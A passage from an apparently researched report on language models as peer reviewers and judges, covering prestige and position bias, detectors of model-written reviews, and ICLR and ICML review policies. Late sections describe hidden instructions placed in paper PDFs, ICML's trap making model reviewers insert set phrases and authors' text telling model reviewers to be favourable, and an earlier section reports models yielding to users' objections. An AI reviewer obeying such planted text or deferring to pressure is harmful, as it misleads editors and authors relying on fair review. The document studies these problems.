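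The strongest predictors were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores. Disagreement among reviewers fell by 9–10% overall, and by almost half for the papers that ICLR 2025 chose for talks. Many scores changed within an hour of the reviews becoming visible, too soon for most authors to have replied. Some of this convergence is deliberate, because the committee members in charge of a paper often ask its reviewers to reach a consensus. Still, human reviewers are open to pressure from colleagues as well as from authors. A survey, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), cites another analysis that found that the initial reviews limit how far an author's reply can move the scores.

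A revision, unlike a reply, changes the work itself. In the simulated conference described earlier, Li and colleagues revised rejected papers in line with the model's reviews and had the model score them again. The average score rose by 0.36 points for human-written papers and 0.30 for model-written ones. The increases may be deserved, though papers picked for their low scores would probably score a little higher the second time even without changes.

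Lu's data provide a check that does not depend on picking low scorers. Four open-weight models scored the first drafts and final versions of EMNLP papers. With author names removed, months of real revision changed the scores very little. The larger model in each of two families scored the final versions 0.12 and 0.07 points higher, and the two smaller models showed no reliable difference.

### The same paper under another name

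Researchers test whether a model favours reputation by giving it the same paper under different authors' names. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) did this with nine models, most of them open-weight, and 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. They attributed each paper to invented authors at eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, then compared the scores for every pairing of a higher-ranked university with a lower-ranked one.

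They recorded two kinds of rating. The final rating is the whole number that the model considers most likely. But a model that gives a paper a 6 has usually assigned some probability to 5 and 7 as well. The graded rating, which the researchers call "soft", uses all of these:

graded rating = sum of (each possible score × the model's probability for that score).

Suppose a model puts 55% on a score of 6 and 45% on 7 when a paper carries a famous university's name, and 65% on 6 and 35% on 7 when it carries a less prestigious one. The final rating is 6 both times, but the graded ratings are 6.45 and 6.35, which shows a small preference for the famous university. The table gives results for the accepted papers, as percentages of comparisons.

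| Model | Rating | Higher for higher-ranked university | Higher for lower-ranked university | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Final | 25.2 | 7.4 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Final | 15.3 | 6.2 | 78.5 |
| QwQ 32B | Final | 22.7 | 9.8 | 67.5 |
| QwQ 32B | Graded | 49.8 | 29.6 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Final | 1.7 | 1.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Graded | 56.8 | 27.7 | 15.5 |
| Ministral 8B | Final | 4.3 | 1.5 | 94.2 |
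| Ministral 8B | Graded | 68.6 | 26.6 | 4.8 |

Ministral 8B looked almost neutral in its final ratings, but its graded ratings favored the higher-ranked university in more than two thirds of comparisons. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that developers' later training teaches models to appear neutral while the underlying preference persists.

Rounding is a simpler explanation. A whole-number final rating hides any small difference, whatever its cause, while a difference of 0.01 in the graded rating counts as a win. The graded ratings show the preference in many more comparisons, but it is not consistently stronger. With ties excluded, Ministral 8B favoured the higher-ranked university in 74% of comparisons by final rating and 72% by graded rating. The figures were 70% and 63% for QwQ 32B, and 61% and 67% for Llama 3.1 70B.

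The researchers' figures for decisions are also a better measure of how much a name matters than a count of wins. Under the higher-ranked universities, QwQ 32B would have accepted 21.4% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17.5% under the lower-ranked ones. It would have rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers under the higher-ranked universities and 7.9% under the lower-ranked ones. So changing the university changed the decision for roughly one paper in 20 to 25.

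An author's rank and publication record had similar effects. Most models scored a paper higher for a senior researcher than for an undergraduate more often than the reverse. All nine scored a paper higher for an author with 100 papers at leading venues than for one with none in at least a fifth of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Results for men's and women's names were mixed. Some reviews mentioned the author's affiliation. One described Carnegie Mellon as a good sign, and another flagged the University of Lagos for a possible lack of resources.

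Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, provide better estimates of the size of the effect, but only for one older model, GPT-4o-mini, and ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. They attributed the papers to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious public university in Massachusetts or California, and collected 80,000 responses to each of five prompts.

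When GPT-4o-mini acted as a journal editor, it scored papers from less prestigious universities about 1% lower. When it acted as a reviewer, it scored them 0.6% lower and recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with 6.7% of papers from more prestigious universities. The editor's penalty appeared in physical, biological and social science and remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The difference in rejection rates was barely significant. Women's rejection rate minus men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

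Showing an author's name seemed to matter more than the author's university, since it lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 points compared with anonymous review. But the study collected only 500 anonymous responses to each prompt, so 1.7 points amounts to about eight rejections, and the result is much less secure than you would expect from the size of the experiment.

Howell and colleagues argue that any such difference is bias, because the text was identical and so the university's name carried no information about it. But the model was reviewing without the information that the text was identical. Reputation can be a fair guide to results that a reviewer cannot check, but only if the reviewer's beliefs about institutions are accurate. When the researchers asked a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent CVs for the same authors, it gave tenure far more often to those at prestigious universities,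 although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones.

### How people respond to prestige

Controlled experiments on human reviewers are rare. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that journals usually forbid submitting a paper to two places at once, and that real decisions matter too much to the people involved for researchers to tamper with them freely.

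Tomkins and colleagues ran an experiment at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, where some reviewers could see the authors' names and others could not. *The present and future of peer review* reports that reviewers who saw the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. *The role of author identities in peer review* points to published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* also notes that the conference had told authors in its call for papers that it would use both kinds of review.

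For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited about 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his little-known former student. The invitation named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% agreed to review when they saw Smith's name, 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's.

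Reviewers who agree to review a paper because they admire Smith might also judge it more kindly, so Huber and colleagues took reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave them one of the three versions. Among those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

That is a difference of 42 percentage points between the two names, while GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate differed by half a point between universities. These differences are not directly comparable as measures of bias, because Huber and colleagues contrasted a Nobel laureate with a near-unknown, a much larger difference in standing than a change of university for an invented author. The paper they used was also borderline, since about half of the anonymous reviewers would have rejected it. GPT-4o-mini reviewed papers that a leading journal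 had already published, and it rejected hardly any of them under any name.

The contrast between an author with 100 leading papers and one with none is closer to the contrast between Smith and Inoua. But Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted how often one author scored higher than the other, and that count can't be converted into a rejection rate. The evidence from people and models points in the same direction but doesn't show which is more biased. Howell and colleagues say that finding out would require human and model reviews of the same papers.

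### Hiding the names

Huber and colleagues think unbiased review requires, at a minimum, that authors and reviewers cannot see each other's names. A randomised trial at a leading economics journal, which Howell and colleagues cite, supports this view. Authors from top institutions had lower acceptance rates when reviewers could not see who they were.

Hiding authors' names may make people less willing to review a paper, as the response to Smith's name suggests. The effect seems small at ordinary journals. When the Finnish Medical Journal began hiding authors' names, the share of invitations that produced a review went from 67% to 66%, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*. A model doesn't turn down invitations, and an editor can delete the names from the file before the model receives it. Howell and colleagues prefer deleting names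 to instructing a model to be fair, because other studies have found that such instructions have unreliable effects.

However, deleting the names does not always hide who wrote a paper. Before Howell and colleagues disguised the ten papers in their study, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of them, although it had no internet access and its training data ended before the journal published them. That data already contained the titles and names from earlier drafts and press coverage. The researchers reworded the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone, which a conference could hardly do with every submission. A model with web search, like the one in the AAAI trial, might find an earlier version online. Human reviewers also recognise well-known authors, but they know mainly their own field, while a model may have been trained on early drafts from every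 field.

When Lu removed names and affiliations from the final EMNLP papers, three of the four models raised their average scores, by 0.04 to 0.08 points. This seems to contradict Howell and colleagues' finding that a named author did better than an anonymous one, but the models were different, and both results are compatible with a preference for prestige. Lu averaged scores across all authors, so anonymity could have slightly raised the scores of many ordinary authors while lowering those of a few eminent ones by more.

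Hiding names also does not stop a reviewer from yielding to objections. The users in Kim and Khashabi's conversations had no name, university or publication record, yet most of the models accepted an argument more readily from them than when it was presented outside a conversation.

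## Does the order of the answers change the verdict?

The usual check for position bias is the *swap test*. A researcher shows the judge the same pair of answers twice, once in each order, and checks whether it picks the same winner.

Zheng and colleagues ran the test in 2023 on answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 conversational tasks. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. The test was hard because GPT-3.5 had written both answers in each pair, and they were often similar in quality.

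### What a judge that ignores the answers would score

Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, regardless of content. To name answer A in both orders, it has to pick the first position when A is first and the second position after the swap, which happens with probability q(1 − q). The same goes for answer B, so

chance of naming the same winner in both orders = 2q(1 − q).

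With q = 0.78, this is 2 × 0.78 × 0.22, or 34%. The judge would pick the first position both times in 61% of pairs and the second position both times in 5%. The formula peaks at 50%, when q is 0.5 and each verdict is equivalent to a coin toss. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders on more than half of a large set of pairs must therefore be responding to something in the answers. Passing the swap test on a single pair is only weak evidence of this, because coin tosses would pass half the time.

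On these near-identical answers, Claude-v1's verdicts looked almost exactly like those of a judge that had not read them. Its 24% corresponds to a q of about 0.86. A judge that picked the first answer at that rate, whatever the answers said, would pick it in both orders for 74% of pairs, and Claude-v1 did so for 75%.

GPT-4's 65% consistency is too high for pure position-following, but some of it was probably luck. GPT-4 picked the answer shown first in both orders for 30% of pairs, and the answer shown second in both orders for 5%. If it judged some pairs on content and picked the first answer with a fixed probability q on the rest, those figures imply that q was about 0.71 and that it judged only about 40% of pairs on content. The other 25 points of consistency would be chance.

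### Twenty-one judges in 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer, so 0 means no overall lean. On MT-Bench, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

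For 17 of the judges, they also reported a *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. They measured it on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
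| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Position bias and the rate of changed verdicts can disagree because position bias measures only a judge's net lean toward one position. If a judge moves toward the first answer on some pairs and toward the second on others, the shifts cancel out. Minimax M2.7, for example, changes its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs but has a position bias of only 0.020.

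The flip rates are a safer guide than the bias figures, which ties may have distorted. A judge that names the same winner in both orders has picked each position once, so only flipped pairs can create a bias. Without ties, the bias can be at most half the flip rate. Nine of the 17 judges exceed that limit. For Qwen 3 8B, the limit is about 0.095, half the bias the study reports. MT-Bench verdicts can be ties, and if a tie counts as a verdict that did not go to the first answer, a judge that often declares ties will look biased even if it ignores the order.

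By that measure, the order of the answers barely affects the best judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on about one pair in 50 on JudgeBench, fewer than on the easier set. Most of the others did worse on JudgeBench's harder questions, and the average flip rate rose from about 10% to 17%. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38% of pairs, not far from the 50% expected from choosing at random. Norman and colleagues switched off or sharply limited the models' built-in reasoning to make them comparable, so some of these judges might be steadier in normal use.

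A developer can easily miss position bias by checking only whether a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same input again. Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of all the judges in the study when it saw the same pair in the same order, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, sent 100 pairs to four small open-weight judges a second time. No judge changed a verdict when the order stayed the same, but the judges changed between 19 and 47 verdicts each when the order was swapped.

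### Subtracting the changes that repetition produces

Other judges give varying verdicts when they compare the same pair of answers repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, at the default setting for randomness. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's majority verdict. The paper is unclear about whether the order stayed fixed across the 50 trials, so order may have caused some of this variation. If a judge like this changes its verdict after the answers are swapped, it might have done so without the swap.

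Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for it with a measure they call *excess*:

excess = share of verdicts that change when the prompt changes − share that change when the same prompt is sent again.

If a judge changes 12 verdicts in 100 after swapping the answers and 9 in 100 after repeating the same prompt, its excess is 3 points. The correction can be large, since Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on everyday questions when it received the same prompt twice. A raw swap test would probably make it look biased even if order had no effect. Excess can slightly understate a bias, because a random change sometimes reverses one caused by the order.

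The researchers applied it to tests from CALM, a benchmark of biases in model judges that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. Each test changes something that should not affect the verdict and counts how many verdicts change. The researchers ran tests for nine biases on seven language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B).

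Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points in the two older models and at most 6 points in the five newer ones. Lukassen and colleagues count a judge as biased only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 5 points. By that standard, none of the five newer models was biased by the order of the answers, by a claim in the prompt that most people preferred the worse answer, or by a famous model's name attached to the worse answer.

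Three other changes still swayed the 2026 judges:

- an emotional tone, such as anger or cheerfulness, in one of the answers;
- an invented citation added to the better answer;
- padding added to the better answer, which all five marked down.

On questions with a definite answer, the five judges picked the better answer in 94% to 98% of the original pairs. After the changes, they picked it in 77% to 84%, averaged over the tests.

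Order is a cleaner test of bias than padding, fake references or emotional rewrites, because moving an answer from first place to second cannot make it better or worse. The effects of those other changes may not all be bias. A padded answer may be worse, and a reader who notices a fake reference has some reason to distrust the text around it. The emotional rewrites came from GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which would make sense if some had damaged the answer. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same rewrites could settle this.

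The study also included eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted option without writing any text. All eight showed position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which did not count as biased. Converting a language model into a decision model may bring the bias back, perhaps because of the new training or the lack of a written explanation, but the experiment could not identify the cause. The bias matters because developers have a strong reason to switch to decision models. The typical 2026 language model in the study cost 37 times as much per verdict as the typical decision model.

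### Where order still has a large effect

Some recent language models are less consistent than those five when the order of the answers changes. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three judges compare summaries of news articles in both orders. The table covers only the pairs on which order affected the verdict.

| Judge | Pairs affected | Second answer both times | First answer both times | Other patterns |
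|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always leaned toward the same position. Zhang and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how strongly position influenced each judge. Their estimates imply that, ties aside, Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries at odds of about 110 to 1. The odds would be about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 5 to 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

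This is hard to reconcile with the 21-judge study, where Haiku 4.5 flipped on only 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 16% of JudgeBench pairs. The task and instructions differed, and if the summaries were close in quality, a small position bias could have decided many of them. GPT-4o-mini's behaviour varies too. It favoured the second summary here, but Yagubyan reports that it favoured the first answer, which won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't use the position bias measured in one study to correct a judge in another setting. Haiku 5.5's good result in October is encouraging, but it came from different texts and does not show that the newer model would be consistent on summaries.

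Order can matter even when there is only one answer to judge. A scoring rubric often lists the possible marks with a description of each, and the judge chooses one, as in a multiple-choice test. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges the same five-point rubrics in ten orders, so that each mark appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by the order would choose the mark in each position 20% of the time.

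On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. If a rubric runs from 1 up to 5, favoring the last option raises all the marks, so what looks like leniency may partly be position bias. The same judge would look harsh if the marks were listed from 5 down to 1.

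Xu and colleagues found that the order of the four candidate answers alone changed which one the judge ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Many of these changes may have been between answers with nearly equal scores, but a developer who uses the judge to pick a single best answer would still get a different one in these cases.

### What averaging can repair

The standard remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and average the results. This removes any overall preference for a position, since each answer appears once in each place, but it does not make the judge better at telling the answers apart.

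Suppose model A's answer is better than model B's on 70 of 100 questions. A judge decides 20 of the pairs correctly, with A better on 14 of them, and picks the first answer on the other 80. With A always first, A wins 94 times. With A always second, it wins 14 times. The average is 54, which favours neither position but is far from 70. In general, if the pairs that the judge decides on content are typical of the rest,

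averaged win rate = s × true win rate + (1 − s) × 50%,

where s is the share of pairs that the judge decides on content. The averaged result shrinks toward a draw, much as a lenient judge's pass rates barely moved as the true share of good work changed. With s at 20%, a ten-point difference between two models shows up as two points.

Zheng and colleagues suggested the stricter rule of counting a win only if the judge names the same winner in both orders, and calling everything else a tie. The ties at least record that the judge failed to decide. Some of the remaining wins will still be luck, because a judge that tossed a coin would name the same winner in both orders half the time.

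Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders can reveal a preference that its verdicts hide. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 30% chance when it comes second. The verdicts contradict each other, but the average of 60% shows a weak preference for A. If the two figures were 90% and 10%, the average would be 50%, which shows no preference. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the decision models' probabilities over both orders, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, so recovering the hidden preferences helped, but not much.

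A judge that returns only a verdict provides less information. In the study by Shaik and colleagues, the verdict from the first order was right on 47% to 51% of the pairs where swapping the answers flipped the verdict. That is close to 50%, which must be the average accuracy over both orders because exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is right. On the pairs that did not flip, the judges were right 60% to 69% of the time, so a verdict that passes the swap test can still be wrong about a third of the time.

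Xu and colleagues found that averaging rubric judges' scores over different orders brought the scores closer to human ratings, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three random orders gave roughly two thirds of the benefit of ten.

The other drawback is that every extra order requires another request. To reserve the second request for the pairs that need it, Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal activity just before its first verdict to predict whether a swap would change that verdict. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, better than predictions from the judge's stated confidence and other outward signs. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

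None of these studies ran the swap test on people, so they cannot show whether human judges are more consistent than models. A person is likely to remember a pair seen a few minutes earlier, so a fair test would have to show the two orders to different people or wait a long time between them.

### Who gains from the order

Position bias alone is not capture because, unlike family preference or deference to eminent authors, it does not depend on who produced the work. If the order is random, the gains and losses even out over many comparisons, but an author whose work the judge compares only once can still lose because of the order.

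When the order is fixed, whoever occupies the favoured position gains every time, even if nobody intended it. Lukassen and colleagues found that CALM's data always showed the better answer first, so they shuffled the order before testing. Norman and colleagues had to make a similar change to RewardBench, another test of judges, because its standard set-up put every preferred answer first. Without these changes, a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate on both tests.

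Conversations also have a fixed order, with the author's objection last. A reviewer that favors the most recent text would repeatedly side with authors, even if it had no tendency to please them. Only a test that changed the order while keeping the speakers the same could distinguish this recency bias from deference.

Someone could also choose the order on purpose. A company comparing its product with a rival's could find out which position its judge favours and put its own answers there. If the judge behaved as Haiku 4.5 did on the summaries, the order would decide most of the close comparisons. This tactic would also meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the favoured party bring about the favour by its own intent and action. Most other biases in model judges do not meet that requirement. An outsider could easily expose the tactic by rerunning the comparison in the opposite order, because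 the advantage would change sides.

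## How many conference reviews do models write, and what do they change?

In the experiments so far, researchers decided when a model would judge and knew which verdicts came from it. Conference reviewers have begun to use models on their own initiative, often without saying so. A *model-written review* is one that a person submits as their own although a model wrote all or almost all of it. The official AAAI-26 reviews don't count, because the conference labelled them. Reviews that a person wrote and a model polished don't count either, but they are hard to tell apart from model-written ones, which causes most of the disagreement about how many reviews models write.

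### How detectors count

The first large estimate did not label individual reviews. Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT overuses and worked out how much model-written text would explain their spread. Suppose people use a certain adjective in 1% of sentences and ChatGPT uses it in 9%. If the adjective now appears in 2% of sentences, a model probably produced about an eighth of them, because

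2% = (7/8 × 1%) + (1/8 × 9%).

The actual method combines many such words. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at several large computer science conferences. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) gives figures of 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP, and reports no significant sign of ChatGPT in reviews for the Nature journals.

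Later studies classify reviews one at a time. A detector scores how much each review resembles model-written text, and the researcher flags every review above a threshold. Reviews from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 help set the threshold, since people wrote almost all of them. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on eight years of ICLR reviews. Gusev set each detector's threshold so that it flagged one in a thousand of 110,080 reviews from before 2023. Shen and Wang trained their own detector on human reviews from 2021 and reviews they generated with a DeepSeek model.

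| ICLR meeting | Shen and Wang's detector | MELD | GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | – | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | – | 62.7% | 16.8% |

Reviewers write the reviews for each meeting the autumn before, so the last row describes autumn 2026. The three detectors give similar figures up to 2025, which is good evidence that the early rise was real. After that, MELD's figure more than triples while GigaCheck's hardly changes.

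The best-known figure for ICLR 2026 is closer to GigaCheck's. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that the detector EditLens labelled 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews as fully model-generated and found some sign of a model in more than half. Pangram sells AI detection, and the post ends by urging conferences to adopt it. But false alarms on purely human text are unlikely to explain the result. EditLens labelled no ICLR review from 2022 as fully generated, and even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce only about eight false alarms in 75,800 reviews.

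It is harder to distinguish a generated review from a heavily edited one. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by looking at a review's ideas as well as its wording. Their detector has several models review the same paper, splits all the reviews into individual claims, and measures how closely the suspect review's claims match the models'. Different models tend to make similar points about a paper, while people make more unusual ones, and polishing a human review doesn't change its points. The table shows the results for reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

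| Detector | Human | Human, refined by a model | Generated by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Sem-Detect | 34% | 61% | 5% |

Nobody knows the true labels, but Sem-Detect's errors on test reviews suggest how far off its figures might be. It detected only about two thirds of the generated reviews when they came from models that were not in its training data, so its 5% figure is probably too low, though correcting for the misses would raise it to only 7% or 8%. It also classed 35% of purely human test reviews as refined. If it made the same errors on the ICLR sample, about half of those reviews were purely human, which is close to EditLens's 44%. The two detectors therefore give similar estimates of how many reviewers used a model at all, but different estimates of how much the model did.

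MELD's 62.7% for ICLR 2027 is not the share of reviews that models wrote either. Gusev tested both detectors on texts of known origin. MELD flagged all 5,000 reviews that five models had written from the papers, and also 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. GigaCheck flagged 65.6% of the model-written reviews and 7.7% of the polished ones. At these rates, even if models had polished every review they did not write, they must have written at least 38% of the 2027 reviews for MELD to flag 62.7%. GigaCheck should then have flagged about 30%, but it flagged 16.8%. At least one of the detectors must therefore behave differently on recent reviews than on the test texts, perhaps because reviewers now use newer models or edit the output more.

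So the share of model-written reviews at ICLR 2026 could be from one in 20 to about one in four, and the share for 2027 is even less certain. Detectors found a similar rise at other venues, and their estimates differed by a similar amount. MELD flagged 18.6% of reviews of papers at NeurIPS 2025, and GigaCheck flagged 9.4%. At ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, MELD flagged 51.5% and GigaCheck 30.2%. Model-written reviews seem to have reached journals later. Shen and Wang's detector flagged 8 of 460 reviews in *Nature Communications* in 2024 and 50 of 406 in 2025.

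### What ICLR and ICML did

ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed this and took responsibility for the result. After complaints about the reviews for its 2026 meeting, ICLR announced that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. It also said it would use detectors only to choose which reviews people should check, because detectors make mistakes.

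The organisers then ran two detectors on every review. ICLR later explained that when both detectors labelled a review entirely generated, the organisers emailed the area chair, the committee member who oversees that paper's reviews. Area chairs were to treat the flag as one possible sign of a poor review, like extreme brevity. Requiring both detectors to agree protects innocent reviewers but misses many generated reviews. In Gusev's data from 2023 onward, which come from different detectors, MELD and GigaCheck both flagged 12.2% of reviews, while one or the other flagged 39.2%.

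ICML banned models from reviewing in 2025, but MELD still flagged 35.5% of that year's reviews. For 2026, ICML offered two policies. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use a language model at all. Under the permissive one, they could use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text, but could not ask it for strengths, weaknesses or a draft. Authors could require the conservative policy for their own papers, but any who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it themselves.

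The organisers based this on two small surveys. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the second, which drew 74 replies, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred to review under the ban and about half would require it as authors. Actual demand was much lower. Only 16.2% of reviewers preferred the ban, and authors required it for 29.4% of papers.

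To catch reviews written by language models, ICML also hid instructions in each paper's PDF. The instructions were invisible to a human reader and told a model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never write both by chance. They estimated a 1 in 10,000 probability of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban, and checked every flagged review by hand.

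*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reported that the trap caught 506 reviewers under the ban, who had written 795 reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers without further review. The post originally said that these papers belonged to 506 "reciprocal" reviewers, meaning authors who had to review in return for submitting a paper. A correction on 26 March 2026 lowered that number to 398, because the other 108 reviewers caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Their violations therefore led to no rejections.

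The trap flagged around 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. It caught careless copying, but a reviewer could escape it by removing the hidden text, rewriting the output or describing the paper to a model without uploading the file. When Kim and colleagues later surveyed the ICML committee, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a model. The true share may well be higher, because the survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught and fewer than one in ten of those eligible replied. Pangram's detector classed only about half of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, though some of the others may have come from people who used a grammar checker, which the rule allowed.

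Authors have used the same trick for their own benefit, by hiding instructions in their papers that tell model reviewers to be favourable.

Ben Recht, in argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, calls the whole operation a farce. He expects reviewers to check for hidden text next year and keep using models, and argues that a process that keeps adding rules and chores drives people to hand the work to a model. He is probably right that the trap will work less well a second time. But authors who had asked for human reviewers could reasonably complain when they didn't get them, and ICML punished only people who had agreed to the ban.

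### A trial of the two policies

ICML's two policies also made a randomised trial possible. Kim and colleagues randomly chose a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy and moved those papers to the ban.

| Outcome | Moved to the ban | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
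| Reviews that Pangram classed as human | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The permissive policy made reviews about 7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. For a second comparison, reviewers willing to follow either policy were randomly assigned to one. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points.

Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy in the first comparison, but not in the second. Adjusting for review length removed about half of the gain. Longer reviews may simply look better. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

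The trial is strong evidence about the effect of policies but weaker evidence about the effect of models, because many reviewers ignored the ban and some of those under the permissive policy never used a model. Pangram's labels suggest that the policy changed how only about a fifth of the reviews were written. The data are compatible with an overall score difference of up to about 0.05 points. If all of that difference came from that fifth, those reviews could have been up to a quarter of a point more generous without the trial detecting it, which on a six-point scale would be enough to matter for some borderline papers.

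Neither policy allowed reviewers to delegate their judgement to a model. Some did anyway, and 36.5% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. But the trial mostly compares people who work alone with people who use a model as an assistant, so it provides little evidence about reviewers who upload the paper and submit whatever the model returns.

### Do model-written reviews give higher scores?

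The evidence on that kind of reviewer comes from reviews that people had already submitted. Emi found that the more a model had contributed to an ICLR 2026 review, the higher the score was. Emi argues that reviewers must have outsourced the judgement as well as the writing, because the average score would have stayed the same if they had only polished their own opinions. This doesn't quite follow, because generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use a model, and reviewers may use one more often for certain kinds of paper.

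In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) removed the second problem by comparing reviews of the same paper. They used a commercial detector, GPTZero, to estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with a model's help. They then took pairs of reviews, one written with a model's help and one without, that gave the same paper different scores. The review written with help gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if there were no tendency either way.

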